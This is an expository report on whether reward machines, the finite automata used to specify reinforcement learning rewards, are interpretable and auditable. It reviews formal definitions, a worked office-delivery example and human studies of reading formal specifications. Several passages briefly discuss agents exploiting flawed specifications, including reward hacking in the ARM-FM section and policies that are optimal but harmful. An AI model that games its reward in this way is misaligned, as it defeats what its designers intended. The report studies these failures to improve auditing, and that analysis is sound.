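# Interpretability and Auditability of Reward Machines

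## What a reward machine is and what is claimed for it

A reward machine is a finite automaton, a small diagram of states joined by arrows, that determines when a reinforcement learning agent receives reward. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, which is produced by a rule called the reward function. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to maximize total reward, with later reward usually counting slightly less than earlier reward. Sheila McIlraith's group at the University of Toronto introduced reward machines in 2018.

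For many tasks, the reward function needs memory. McIlraith's (2021) lecture slides, *Formal Languages and Automata for Reward Function Specification and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that must visit four places, A, B, C and D, in that order. Written as ordinary code, the reward function keeps a hidden counter, raises it as the agent reaches each place in turn, and returns 1 when the agent arrives at D after the other three. An observer who can't see the counter can watch the agent arrive at D twice and receive 1 the first time and 0 the second, without seeing why. The reward machine for the same task replaces the counter with four states, connected in a ring by arrows labelled with the names of the places.

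People who work on reward machines often call them interpretable because of that diagram. The word covers several largely unrelated claims, and telling them apart requires the definition and one machine worked through in full.

### The definition

A reward machine is defined over a vocabulary P, a finite set of named events, such as "at the office", that the machine can react to. The label for a step is the set of events that are true at that step. A vocabulary of n events allows 2ⁿ different labels, and 2ᴾ stands for the set of all of them. A separate program, the labelling function, produces each label from the environment's state before the step, the action, and the state afterwards.

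A simple reward machine over P, as Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it, has five parts:

- U, a finite set of machine states
- u₀, the start state, which belongs to U
- F, a set of end states, none of which belongs to U
- δᵤ : U × 2ᴾ → U ∪ F, the transition function, which gives the next state for every pair of machine state and label
- δᵣ : U × 2ᴾ → ℝ, the reward output, which gives a number for every such pair

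Since δᵤ is a function, each pair of machine state and label leads to exactly one next state. A simple reward machine takes only labels as input, so it has no access to coordinates, speeds or actions unless someone has defined events based on them. General reward machines output a reward function in each state instead of a number, and that function can depend on things the diagram does not show. Details vary between papers. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), for instance, the reward depends only on the machine states before and after a step, so any two labels that cause the same move between states give the same reward.

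### The office coffee machine

The standard example is a small office drawn as a grid. The agent moves one square at a time in four directions. It picks up coffee at a coffee square and mail at the mail square, and it breaks a decoration by stepping on one. The vocabulary has eight events: coffee, mail, office, decoration, and the four marked places A, B, C and D. The task is to deliver coffee to the office without breaking any decoration.

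Toro Icarte and colleagues use a machine with two ordinary states for this, and McIlraith writes out the condition on every arrow. The names "delivered" and "broken" for the end states are this report's own.

| Machine state | Condition on the label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | neither coffee nor decoration | u₀ | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee, no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration, whatever else is true | broken | 0 |
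| u₁ (coffee collected) | neither office nor decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | office, no decoration | delivered | 1 |
| u₁ | decoration, whatever else is true | broken | 0 |

Eight events give 256 possible labels, so two states give 512 combinations of state and label. Six rows cover them all, because each state has three conditions and exactly one of them holds for any label. Much of the notation's appeal is that it is this compact.

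Suppose the agent wanders into the office, fetches coffee, collects the mail and returns to the office. Steps with an empty label don't change the machine's state, so we can omit them and write the label sequence as {office}, {coffee}, {mail}, {office}. The machine starts in u₀. The first label, {office}, contains neither coffee nor decoration, so the machine stays in u₀ and outputs a reward of 0. At {coffee} it moves to u₁ and again outputs 0. At {mail} it stays in u₁, because the task doesn't involve mail. At the second {office} it moves to "delivered" and outputs 1. If {decoration} replaces {mail} in the sequence, the machine moves from u₁ to "broken" and the episode ends before the agent returns to the office, so the total reward is 0.

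In the table, the agent earns 0 for breaking a decoration, the same as for doing nothing, so all it loses is the chance to earn 1. Suppose the floor were slippery, so that a thirteen-step route past a decoration carried a 5 percent risk of breaking it, while a safe detour took fifteen steps. In their grid experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues multiply the value of reward by 0.9 for each step of delay. At that rate, the two extra steps cut the value of the delivery to 81 percent, while the risk cuts it only to 95 percent, so the best policy is to risk the decoration. In *Lecture 2*, a set of slides from Utrecht University, Alechina and Logan set the reward for stepping on a decoration to minus infinity in their version of the office. With that change, the detour is better however small the risk. Both machines end the episode when a decoration breaks, so a reader who looked only at the arrows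 would think they specified the same task.

### Why the policy must see the machine state

On a square between the coffee and the office, the agent should move towards the coffee if it doesn't have any yet, and towards the office if it does. A policy that depends only on the square has to behave the same way in both cases. The policy therefore also needs the machine state, and it chooses an action a based on the pair (s, u), where s is the state of the environment and u is the state of the machine.

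The product is the combined system whose states are pairs (s, u) of an environment state s and a machine state u. A map of 100 squares and a machine with two ordinary states give 200 pairs. When the agent moves from s to s′, the labelling function computes the label for that move, the label takes the machine from u to u′, and the product goes from (s, u) to (s′, u′). The reward in the product doesn't depend on the history, because u records the part of the history that affects the reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that every policy has the same expected return in the product as in the original task, so any standard learning algorithm can run on the product unchanged.

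### Label sequences that can occur

The machine has a defined response to every label sequence, but the actual environment can produce only some of them. These are the attainable label sequences. No square in the office has two marks, so a label never contains more than one event, and only 9 of the 256 labels can occur: the empty label and the eight with a single event. The map also limits the order in which labels can occur. The shortest delivery on McIlraith's map takes ten steps to reach the coffee and three more to reach the office, so {office} can never come directly after {coffee}.

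A reward machine can contain faults that have no effect until the map changes. Alechina and Logan's diagram for a task with both coffee and mail has two. One arrow leaves the start state for "coffee, no decoration" and another for "mail, no decoration", so a label with coffee and mail together would satisfy both, though the definition allows only one next state. Further on, the arrow that carries the reward of 1 requires only the office, so a label with office and decoration together would earn full reward despite a broken decoration. Neither fault has any effect on the current map. A coffee machine in the mail room would trigger the first, and a potted plant in the office would trigger the second, without any change to the reward machine.

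Some recent work builds attainability into its methods. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) counts a learned machine as equivalent to the true one if the two give the same rewards on every trajectory that has some chance of occurring, even if the machines themselves differ. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) has a language model write down which events can hold together, for example that an object with a shape always has a colour too. The system uses these rules to discount physically impossible labels, which can arise because the vision model that supplies the labels sometimes gets them wrong.

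The diagram does not show which sequences are attainable. That depends on the environment and the detectors, so an auditor needs another source for it.

### What "interpretable" covers

The word "interpretable" covers at least three claims about reward machines, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The claims are that a person can read the machine and understand the task, that an algorithm can check the machine or the agent against a stated requirement, and that the machine's state explains what the agent is doing.

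Toro Icarte and colleagues want to give the learning algorithm access to the reward function. Ordinarily the algorithm receives only the reward value, not the rule that produces it. With the reward machine, it can compute after every real step what would have happened from each of the other machine states, and learn from all the results. An agent that enters the office without coffee, for example, still learns a route it will need later. In one experiment, a simulated running robot earned reward for laps between two points. With this method it completed nine laps on average by the end of training, while the standard algorithm was still no better than random after 30 million steps. This is good evidence that the structure helps a learning algorithm, but it does not show whether it also helps people. The paper makes no claim about human readers, and the closest it comes to claiming a benefit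 for people is to suggest that formal languages may make rewards easier to specify.

Other sources make similar claims about how easily people can understand reward machines. McIlraith's 2021 slides mention a vocabulary of "human-interpretable" events. Parac and Ardon describe reward machines as interpretable specifications of how a task unfolds over time. Krug and Neider use machines that test the environment's variables directly (for example, whether a coordinate is between 2 and 3) instead of relying on named events. They say these machines give the user an interpretable picture of the task and a step-by-step account of what the agent needs to do. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) lists reward machines among several formal languages that offer an intuitive way to specify tasks. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), however, calls temporal logic,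 a formal language for statements about order in time, more concise and intuitive than reward machines. These are all the impressions of people who write formal specifications professionally. Experiments would be needed to show how well other readers understand reward machines. The experiments that Parac and Ardon report instead measure how often agents succeed and how closely generated machines match an expert's.

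Even when an automaton is readable, it may not be the reward function the agent trains on. In *RLAF*, Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025) call their automata an interpretable abstraction, and they call one of their scores interpretable because each of its terms corresponds to a subgoal. But the agent never receives that score. The automaton is used only to rank pairs of trajectories, in one variant by the number of subgoals completed in order and the distance left to the next. A separate model then learns a reward function that reproduces the rankings, and the agent trains on that model's output. Reading the automaton therefore explains how the trajectories were ranked, but to know what the agent is rewarded for, a reader would have to examine the learned model, which the automaton does not make readable.

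The claim about checking has a firmer basis, since a reward machine is finite and a program can examine all its states and transitions. Parac and Ardon use this to compare machines written by a language model with machines written by experts. Of 120 machines, 114 gave the same result as the expert's on every label sequence, and the other six were malformed. Alechina and Logan go further and claim in their slides that a declarative specification guarantees that the agent's policy conforms to it. A later slide limits the guarantee to optimal policies and to machines derived from a version of temporal logic, and requires that the specification can be satisfied in the environment. Optimality is the hardest condition to meet. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that learning reaches an optimal policy when the algorithm stores a separate value for every state and action and tries each pair infinitely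 often. The proof does not apply to neural networks, which most practical systems use, and Krug and Neider say the same about the neural version of their own method. A formal specification therefore does not by itself guarantee that a trained agent will conform to it.

The claim about explanation is the most ambitious, and its wording varies. Alechina and Logan say that declarative specifications make the agent's behaviour easier to explain. McIlraith presents a machine learned from experience as a "more human interpretable concept of what the agent is trying to do". *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* describes each machine state as encoding how far the agent has advanced towards the goal. This last description is the safest because it concerns the past. In the office example, u₁ records that the agent has collected coffee and broken nothing, but not where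 the agent is heading or why.

Toro Icarte and colleagues give an example that illustrates this, though they use it for another purpose. They also test a method that splits the task at the reward machine's transitions and learns each part separately. An agent trained this way learns to go to the nearest coffee machine, even when using a more distant one closer to the office would make the whole trip shorter. An optimal agent takes the shorter trip. Both agents pass through u₀, u₁ and "delivered" and earn a reward of 1. Because the sequence of machine states is the same for both, it cannot explain why they take different routes.

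### Verification and validation

The sense of interpretability that matters for an audit is the ability to predict which courses of events a specification rewards. These predictions can be right or wrong, so they test a reader's understanding better than a general impression of clarity does. For example, readers should be able to tell that the office machine still outputs 1 on delivery if the agent visits the office before fetching the coffee, picks up coffee twice, or wanders for a thousand steps first, although that delay lowers what the 1 is worth to the learner. They should also know that breaking a decoration after the delivery doesn't cancel the reward, because the machine has already stopped.

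Predicting what a specification permits is different from deciding whether to permit it. Engineers distinguish verification, which means showing that something meets its written specification, from validation, which means judging whether the specification expresses what people want.

The office machine is small enough to verify by hand. One requirement is that the agent never earns reward if it breaks a decoration before the delivery. In both ordinary states, every label that contains a decoration leads to "broken" with reward 0, and nothing leads out of "broken". The requirement therefore holds for every label sequence, whether or not the environment can produce it. For larger systems, this kind of check is done with a model checker, an algorithm that decides whether every run of a formal model has a stated property and produces a counterexample if one does not.

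No such procedure exists for validation, and versions of a task can easily differ, even in specialists' slides. Alechina and Logan state their office task in English as delivering coffee and mail exactly once without stepping on decorations. They also give a temporal logic formula, which requires the agent to stay stopped forever after the delivery, and a reward machine, which has no transition that depends on stopping and outputs 0 for anything that happens after the delivery, including a second delivery. The difference is harmless if the episode ends at the office. Otherwise, the formula forbids behaviour that the machine only leaves unrewarded. A program could find this mismatch once someone had written both versions down, but it could not determine which one the people in the office would prefer, or whether they would rather have asked for something else.

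Toro Icarte and colleagues write that a designer may forget to penalise some undesirable change in the environment, and that the resulting policy will then be optimal under the specification but harmful in practice. They think reward machines do not solve this problem in general.

The two kinds of check are easy to confuse. *ARM-FM* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes reward machines and a language model prompted as a critic reviews them. The critic's instructions include confirming that the machine handles every possible change in the key conditions, and ensuring that the size of the rewards does not allow reward hacking, where an agent collects reward in a way its designer never intended. The critic's reply does not prove either point. An ordinary program could list the labels and look for gaps to determine whether every change is handled. It could not tell from the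 transitions alone whether hacking is possible, because what counts as a hack depends on what the designer wanted.

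## Whether people can tell what a formal specification allows

No published experiment seems to measure how accurately people read reward machines. The available evidence comes from related notations, mostly temporal logic, and a few small studies of state machines. In most of these experiments, researchers gave people a specification and asked what it permits, which an auditor of a reward machine also has to work out. People often did much worse than the word "interpretable" suggests. Some of the causes are specific to logical formulas, but others probably affect diagrams too.

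### Judging every permitted plan

The experiment that most resembles an audit is in *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023). STL stands for signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic with numbers and time windows. Its operator G ("globally") requires a condition to hold at every moment of a window, and F ("finally") requires it to hold at least once. For example, G[0,20](x < 5) requires the x coordinate to stay below 5 from step 0 to step 20, while F[0,20](x < 5) requires it to be below 5 at least once in that window.

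Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults from a university volunteer pool and by emailing research groups in formal methods, the field that writes and proves specifications mathematically. Each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. Each case had a map for a game of capture the flag and a specification that limited what the blue team could do. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who stood still. Participants judged whether the specification was valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins; invalid, because no plan can satisfy it; or invalid, because some plan satisfies it and loses. They received instructions on the notation and practice questions with feedback, and were paid for each correct answer.

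A specification is valid only if every plan it permits does what was intended, and readers can overlook a plan that doesn't. Suppose the agent starts at home, and the specification requires it to be at the flag at some moment in the first 20 steps and at home at some moment in the first 30. The agent meets the requirement about home at step 0, so it can walk to the flag and stay there. Most readers will instead picture it fetching the flag and carrying it back. Because the agent is allowed to stay at the flag, the specification is invalid, even though it also permits plans that bring the flag home.

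On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking one of the three answers at random would give 33 percent. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would give about 50 percent, more than the average participant scored.

Unfamiliar symbols don't explain the result. Siu and colleagues showed each specification as a raw formula, as English text with one condition per line, or as a decision tree, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. Length and depth of nesting made no significant difference either, though the specifications were all fairly short (17 to 49 symbols) and there was a slight trend towards more errors on the complex ones. People who rated themselves more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher, with a rank correlation of 0.28,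 where 1 would be a perfect match.

### The bias towards approval

The average combines two opposite results. More often than not, participants were right when the specification was valid and wrong when it permitted a losing plan, and both effects were large. An auditor would much prefer the opposite pattern, because a sound specification gets reviewed again if someone wrongly rejects it, while a faulty one goes into use if someone wrongly approves it.

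Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for a single winning plan and stopped once they found one. In the flag example above, that habit leads to the wrong answer. They also cite older psychological research in which people took longer to process negative information than positive. They summarize experiments in which Rick Vinter found a similar bias among computer scientists trained in Z, another formal specification language.

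Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. The 13 who rated their familiarity with formal methods at 4 or 5 out of 5 were very confident, and about equally so whether their answers were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. Thirteen is a small sample, and Siu and colleagues note that experts seldom check specifications by hand. Still, the result is a concern for organizations that rely on an expert's assurance that a specification "looks right."

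### Asking readers for examples

If people approve faulty specifications because they stop at the first good example, making them work through more examples might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *STL*, at the same laboratory and with Siu as a co-author. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications for a similar game, in which blue had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to a red player. This time, participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

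A control group answered "valid" or "invalid" without drawing anything. Two other groups first had to draw paths on the map, either three that satisfied the specification and won before answering "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software checked each path against the specification and rejected those that violated it.

| Group | Mean accuracy | Mean time |
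|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65 percent. All three groups beat chance, but their accuracy did not differ significantly, even though the people who drew paths spent about twice as long on the task. After exclusions, each group had only about 15 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

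The paths participants drew suggest why drawing didn't help more. In the group without feedback, 34 percent of the paths broke the specification they were meant to satisfy, so many participants had misread it. But when a specification was invalid, participants who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it. They could draw three permitted, winning paths and conclude that the specification was valid without finding the permitted path that loses. Hurley and colleagues think drawing may have focused people on only some of the possibilities. One participant described a better method: imagining that the robot wanted to be caught and asking whether the rules would stop it.

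The rise from 45 to 65 percent is not good evidence of progress, because the experiments differed. Random guessing would score 33 percent in the earlier one, which offered three answers, and 50 percent in the later one, which offered two. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect performance scores 100, the results become 18 and 30. This correction assumes that people guess evenly between the answers, which the bias towards approval contradicts. In the earlier experiment, participants also got no credit if they correctly saw that a specification was invalid but chose the wrong reason. Hurley and colleagues used longer specifications, of 43 to 97 symbols, which should have made their task harder, but they also excluded eight people who gave up, which probably raised the average. They judge that an accuracy between 60 and 70 percent would be unacceptable for most practical uses.

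The bias towards approval did not clearly recur in the later experiment, where whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on accuracy. But Hurley and colleagues had fewer participants and gave each person a third as many cases, so they were less likely to detect the bias. Removing the third answer may also have changed how people approached the question. I consider the bias likely but not settled.

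### Misconceptions about temporal logic

Validation can go wrong even when the reader understands every line. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied the more basic question of whether people know what the lines mean. They used linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes sequences of states without time windows. The project began after two of them attended a talk on robot planning where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the speaker's introduction to LTL.

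The study had four rounds of questions over two years. In the first, 90 students helped generate the questions. The later rounds tested 57 students, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. When translating formulas into English, the two groups of students made errors in 23 and 24 percent of their answers, and the researchers in 15 percent. Translating English into formulas was much harder, with errors in 47 percent of answers for both groups of students and 28 percent for the researchers.

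Many of the errors followed patterns. In LTL, "red until green" means that green must come on at some point. Half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11 who talked aloud, thought that red could stay on forever. Others thought that red has to go off when green comes on, which the formula doesn't require. Readers also tended to read in an "always" that wasn't there. A formula such as "if red is on, it is on again three steps later" applies only to the first state unless "always" comes before it.

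In one writing task, participants had to write a formula that is true only if the red light is on in exactly one state. A typical wrong answer was "eventually, red is on and is never on again afterwards", which also allows the light to be on in any number of earlier states. The people who wrote it seem to have read "eventually" as "the first time". Two formal methods researchers and 15 students made this kind of mistake. A model checker would not have warned them, because it checks the formula as written.

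The lower error rates for reading may overstate how well people understand formulas, because someone can correctly translate a formula as "red is on until green is on" without revealing what they think "until" means. Greenman and colleagues therefore also showed people a specific sequence of states and asked whether it satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers and found that people did better at this task than participants in Siu and colleagues' own study had done at judging all permitted plans. Correct answers significantly outnumbered incorrect ones in every comparison except one, where the sequence did not satisfy the formula, so here too people had the most trouble noticing a failure.

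An experiment on Z by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, which Siu and colleagues also describe, found a similar decline. Students in a specification course recognized symbols correctly 89 percent of the time, but interpreted logical implications correctly only 79 percent of the time and incomplete operations 63 percent.

### Writing rules in different languages

Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic*, ran a much larger experiment, though it tested writing specifications rather than reading them. They asked 215 students at the University of Vienna to formalize rules from banking, medicine and construction, for example that a branch manager must evaluate the risk of a loan before signing the contract. They randomly assigned each student to LTL, property specification patterns or event processing language (EPL). The patterns are ready-made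 phrases such as "a precedes b". An EPL specification starts with a verdict on whether the rule is satisfied and lists the patterns of events that change it.

Three of the researchers graded how far each answer captured the meaning of the rule.

| Language | Bachelor's students | Master's students |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | 28% | 31% |
| Specification patterns | 50% | 47% |
| EPL | 38% | 50% |

Of the three, EPL is the most like a reward machine, because an EPL specification keeps a current status and updates it as events arrive. Its higher scores give some reason to hope that people find it easier to describe a task this way than with a formula. But even the best groups captured only about half of the meaning, although they had a week with the training material and could consult their notes. People also read a reward machine as they write it, so similar misreadings can introduce errors before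 an auditor sees it.

### Experiments on state machines

In *Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages*, Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson tested 12 graduate students, six in computer science and six in aeronautics, on state machines that described real aerospace systems. This is one of the smallest studies, but its notation is the closest to that of reward machines. They varied six features of the notation and asked questions about each version. Some questions required participants to find a transition or explain a line, and others to work out the machine's output for a given input or to change the specification.

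People consistently answered questions about a machine's overall structure correctly, whether they saw it as a diagram, a table or text. They also did well on questions about the conditions that trigger transitions. This is the most encouraging result for reward machines in any of these experiments. However, the questions were mostly local. Typically, participants were given some conditions and asked whether a flight computer could be in a particular mode under them. None of the sample questions printed in the paper was about whether every possible run meets a requirement, which Siu's participants found very hard to judge.

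The participants found the diagram useful for an overview but cumbersome for questions about what triggers a transition. When they could choose a format, all 12 used the table for one question and ten used it for the next. For complicated conditions, nine ranked tables as the most readable format, and seven ranked logical formulas as the least readable. Papers on reward machines usually present them as diagrams with a logical formula on each arrow. If auditors have similar preferences, a table of transitions would serve them better.

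Familiarity with the notation seemed to matter more than familiarity with the subject. The aeronautics students knew this kind of system, but they took almost four hours, while the computer scientists took about three and were comparably accurate. Zimmerman and colleagues had expected the aeronautics students' knowledge to help them more. An auditor who knows offices or robots well but has never used automata may have the same difficulty.

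The most striking result concerns hierarchies, in which one state contains a smaller machine. All 12 participants said that the hierarchical version was easier to read than the flat one, but half of them misread it without noticing, and they did not make the same errors with the flat version. Internal events, which are signals that one part of a machine sends to trigger transitions in another, produced a similar result. Seven of the 12 participants ranked the version with these signals as more readable, yet 11 failed to edit it correctly. Simple reward machines have neither feature, so these errors wouldn't arise. Zimmerman and colleagues call the study preliminary, which is fair given that it had only 12 participants.

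Liebel and Tichy (2015), in *Comparing Comprehensibility of Modelling Languages for Specifying Behavioural Requirements*, compared timed automata (automata with clocks) with a kind of sequence diagram that shows the order of messages between components. They found no significant difference in how well 22 undergraduates understood the two notations, but those who worked with sequence diagrams answered significantly more questions in the time available. A sample of 22 can reveal only large differences, so this doesn't show that the notations are equivalent. It does count against assuming that automata are inherently easier to read than other notations.

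### Ratings and measured understanding

Researchers have mostly not tested their claims that formal specifications are interpretable. Siu and colleagues searched a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people could interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited social science research in support, but none built those findings into its method. None of the 25 tested whether anyone other than the authors could interpret the specifications. The search covered temporal logic and not reward machines, but the two literatures share some authors. Hurley and colleagues name six papers that claim to learn interpretable models or policies but don't test them on people. Alberto Camacho and McIlraith wrote one of the six.

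When researchers consult people, they sometimes ask for opinions instead of measuring performance. In *AUTOSPEC*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present a system that revises safety rules for AI agents. A typical rule blocks commands that destroy files unless the files are temporary. The researchers asked ten practitioners to compare these rules with the explanations of a language model that classified the agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe. The rules scored 4.97 out of 5 for interpretability, against 3.45 for the language model, and 4.80 for trust, against 2.77.

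The score of 4.97 and the 45 percent accuracy measure different things, so they don't conflict. For each of four scenarios, Ma and colleagues showed participants what the agent had done, whether it was actually safe, and how each method explained the agent's decision. Participants then rated how easy the decision was to understand. They never had to predict what a rule would do in a new case, so a participant who had misread a rule could still give it the top rating. The rules are also simpler than a reward machine, because each one is applied to a single event at a time.

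The ratings still have some value. Practitioners suggested specific changes to the rules but had little idea how to correct the language model, which makes the rules easier to maintain. But a readable rule can still be a bad one. In the same paper, the rules that experts had originally written for a simulated household robot missed 35 of 52 unsafe runs, even though they were in the same symbolic form as the rules the practitioners liked.

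Where researchers collected both opinions and results, the two often did not match, so opinions alone can mislead. Among the master's students whom Czepa and colleagues assigned to LTL, 46 percent agreed that their answers were correct and only 12 percent disagreed, but on average the answers captured 31 percent of the intended meaning. Siu's participants tended to prefer English text to formulas and decision trees, but were no more accurate with it.

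### Applying the results to reward machines

A small automaton does have some advantages over a formula. In the flag example, the faulty specification lets the agent satisfy the "home" requirement before it has been to the flag. A reward machine for the same task would stay in its initial state until the agent reached the flag, and would respond to "home" only after that. The arrows show the order of events, and being at home at step 0 gives no reward. The machine also takes an arrow the first time the arrow's condition holds. Several of Greenman's participants wrongly thought that "eventually" worked this way, so on this point the automaton fits people's intuitions better than LTL does.

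A reader can also check a reward machine systematically. For the office machine, this means going through its six transitions and asking whether each has the right next state and reward. That covers every label sequence without requiring the reader to imagine any of them. A temporal logic formula has no equivalent list to check. I therefore expect people to do better on a small reward machine than on the formulas in these experiments, at least if they work through the transitions and don't just look at the picture. That advantage may not last as machines grow.

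The bias towards approval is harder to dismiss, because translating the formulas into English did not make Siu's participants significantly more accurate. This suggests that much of the difficulty was in thinking of the plans that go wrong. A diagram may even encourage readers to stop at a good example, because the intended route is usually its most prominent part. For example, a reader who follows the office machine from coffee to delivery has found one good run but has not yet checked what else earns the reward.

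Everyday names may also mislead readers. Vinter's participants fell back on informal reasoning when a specification referred to things in the real world, as the events in a reward machine nearly always do. A reader who sees "office" on an arrow may assume that somebody receives the coffee there, when the event only means that the agent is on a certain square. Greenman and colleagues saw a related problem in a version of LTL that used "after" for "in the next state". Some students wrote "red after green", as in ordinary English, and the software accepted it as a formula with a different meaning.

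Reward machines also raise a difficulty that none of these experiments tested. The specifications in Siu's game either permit a plan or forbid it, whereas a reward machine assigns numbers, and the agent will accept a small loss for a larger gain. As the slippery office floor showed, two machines with the same transitions can lead to different behaviour. To predict the behaviour, a reader has to compare rewards, delays and probabilities as well as follow the transitions. Siu's participants had the map in front of them, but someone who has only the machine can't spot a reward that the agent can never earn, which is the counterpart of a specification that no plan can satisfy.

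### Better presentation and training

Siu and colleagues want researchers to stop claiming that formal specifications are inherently interpretable, though they do not conclude that such specifications are useless to people. They suggest several ways to make them more interpretable. One is to show a reader several specifications and ask which is valid, so that the reader cannot simply approve. Another is to show examples of permitted behaviour next to the specification. They also propose rewriting specifications into equivalent forms that suit human readers.

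The results with hand-drawn paths suggest that the choice of examples matters. People who pick their own tend to pick ones they already had in mind. Hurley and colleagues propose that software find edge cases instead, meaning behaviour that only just satisfies the specification and may not be what its author wanted. For the office machine, a program could show the sequence {office}, {coffee}, {office}, which earns 1, next to {coffee}, {decoration}, {office}, which earns 0. The reader would then decide whether each result is right, which is easier than inventing the sequences.

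Both groups at Lincoln Laboratory look outside computer science for ideas about training. Auditors, lawyers and compliance officers spend their careers looking for conduct that satisfies the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose, and they may be better at this than people who are used to writing rules. Greenman and colleagues, drawing on research into teaching, warn that explaining the notation more clearly is unlikely to correct misconceptions by itself. They expect learner-centred activities to work much better than direct instruction alone, and they offer their own test questions for training. A single session may also be too short. Hurley and colleagues note that most of the strong results for active teaching come from courses lasting a semester or more.

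Researchers could test this directly on reward machines without much difficulty. They could give people a small machine, a map and a requirement in plain English, and ask whether every sequence of events that earns the reward meets the requirement. Half of the machines should contain a fault, and researchers should report the results for sound and faulty machines separately, because a single average can hide the bias towards approval. They should also ask participants what reward particular label sequences earn, to distinguish people who can't follow the machine from those who can but don't think of the sequence that reveals the fault.

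## What the diagram leaves out when machines are large, learned or generated

A reader can check the office machine one row at a time because it has only six rows, the table gives every reward, and a person chose every condition. Many reward machines lack at least one of these advantages, though they can still look tidy on the page. Some have thousands of transitions, and others keep their rewards in separate code. A machine produced by a learning algorithm or a language model may contain transitions that nobody has considered.

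### Size

A reward machine's only memory is its current state, so it needs a separate state for every situation it has to distinguish. If the agent must collect n items in a fixed order, the state only has to record how many the agent has collected, which takes n + 1 states. If any order is allowed, the state has to record which items the agent has collected, which takes 2ⁿ states because each item is either collected or not.

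| Items | States, fixed order | States, any order | Arrows for collecting an item, any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 80 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 5,120 |

The last column assumes that the agent collects one item at a time. At ten seconds per arrow, a reader would need about 14 hours to check the ten-item machine, and a rule against breaking decorations would add roughly a thousand arrows. In practice, the reader would check the program that generated the machine instead, and the diagram would no longer be much use.

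Restricting the order of subtasks makes the machine smaller. In one of Parac and Ardon's test tasks, the agent must visit six objects, two each in red, blue and green. Without restrictions, this would take 64 states. But the agent has to visit both red objects before any blue one and both blue objects before any green one, so the machine needs only ten states, plus one for when the agent breaks this rule. Some rewards need more memory than any finite machine has. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a reward machine can't count without limit. Although it can reward every tenth delivery, it can't give a reward equal to the number of deliveries so far.

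More compact notations exist, but each has rules that the reader must learn. One option is to draw several small machines that run side by side. Ten two-state machines, with 20 states in total, replace the 1,024 states of the ten-item machine. The reader has to know that all ten run at once and that the task is complete only when every one has finished. The method also works only for independent goals, because none of the small machines can express a rule such as "mail before coffee".

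In a hierarchical reward machine, one machine can call another, as a program calls a subroutine. Suppose the agent must serve ten rooms in a fixed order, using the same five-stage routine in each. A flat machine needs 51 states, while a hierarchical one needs 11 for the rooms and six for the routine. But the flat machine has an arrow from each of its first 50 states for a rule against breaking decorations. In the hierarchical version, the rule might appear only in the machine for the rooms. Whether it applies while the routine is running then depends on how calls work, which the diagram doesn't show. Readers could realistically get this wrong, since half of the participants in Zimmerman and colleagues' study misread a hierarchical specification without noticing.

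First-order reward machines have arrows with conditions about whole classes of objects, such as "the agent has collected every item". One such arrow can replace the 1,024 states. Something must still record which items the agent has collected, but the diagram no longer shows that record. The reader also needs to know that, by the usual rules of logic, "the agent has collected every letter" is true in a building that contains no letters, so the agent could earn the reward without doing anything.

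### Rewards that the graph does not show

The diagram of a general reward machine, whose states output reward functions instead of numbers, can leave out almost everything about the task. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a general machine with a single state can express any reward function that depends only on the current step. Its diagram is a circle with an arrow back to itself, whether the function inside is one line of code that gives a reward of 1 for a delivery or a neural network with millions of parameters. With more states, the diagram shows which events switch the agent from one reward function to another, but not what any of those functions reward.

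Auditors need the definitions of a reward machine's events as well as the machine itself, even if it is a simple reward machine, where every transition has a fixed number. A designer can hide just as much in those definitions as in reward functions on the transitions. Suppose an event called "good step" is true whenever some unpublished program accepts the agent's last action. A one-state machine that outputs 1 for "good step" and 0 otherwise is a simple reward machine. Anyone can read it, but they would learn almost nothing about the task from it.

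It may also be unclear which type of machine a system uses. The formal definition in *ARM-FM* lets the reward depend on the environment's state and the action, but every machine printed in the paper has fixed numbers on its transitions.

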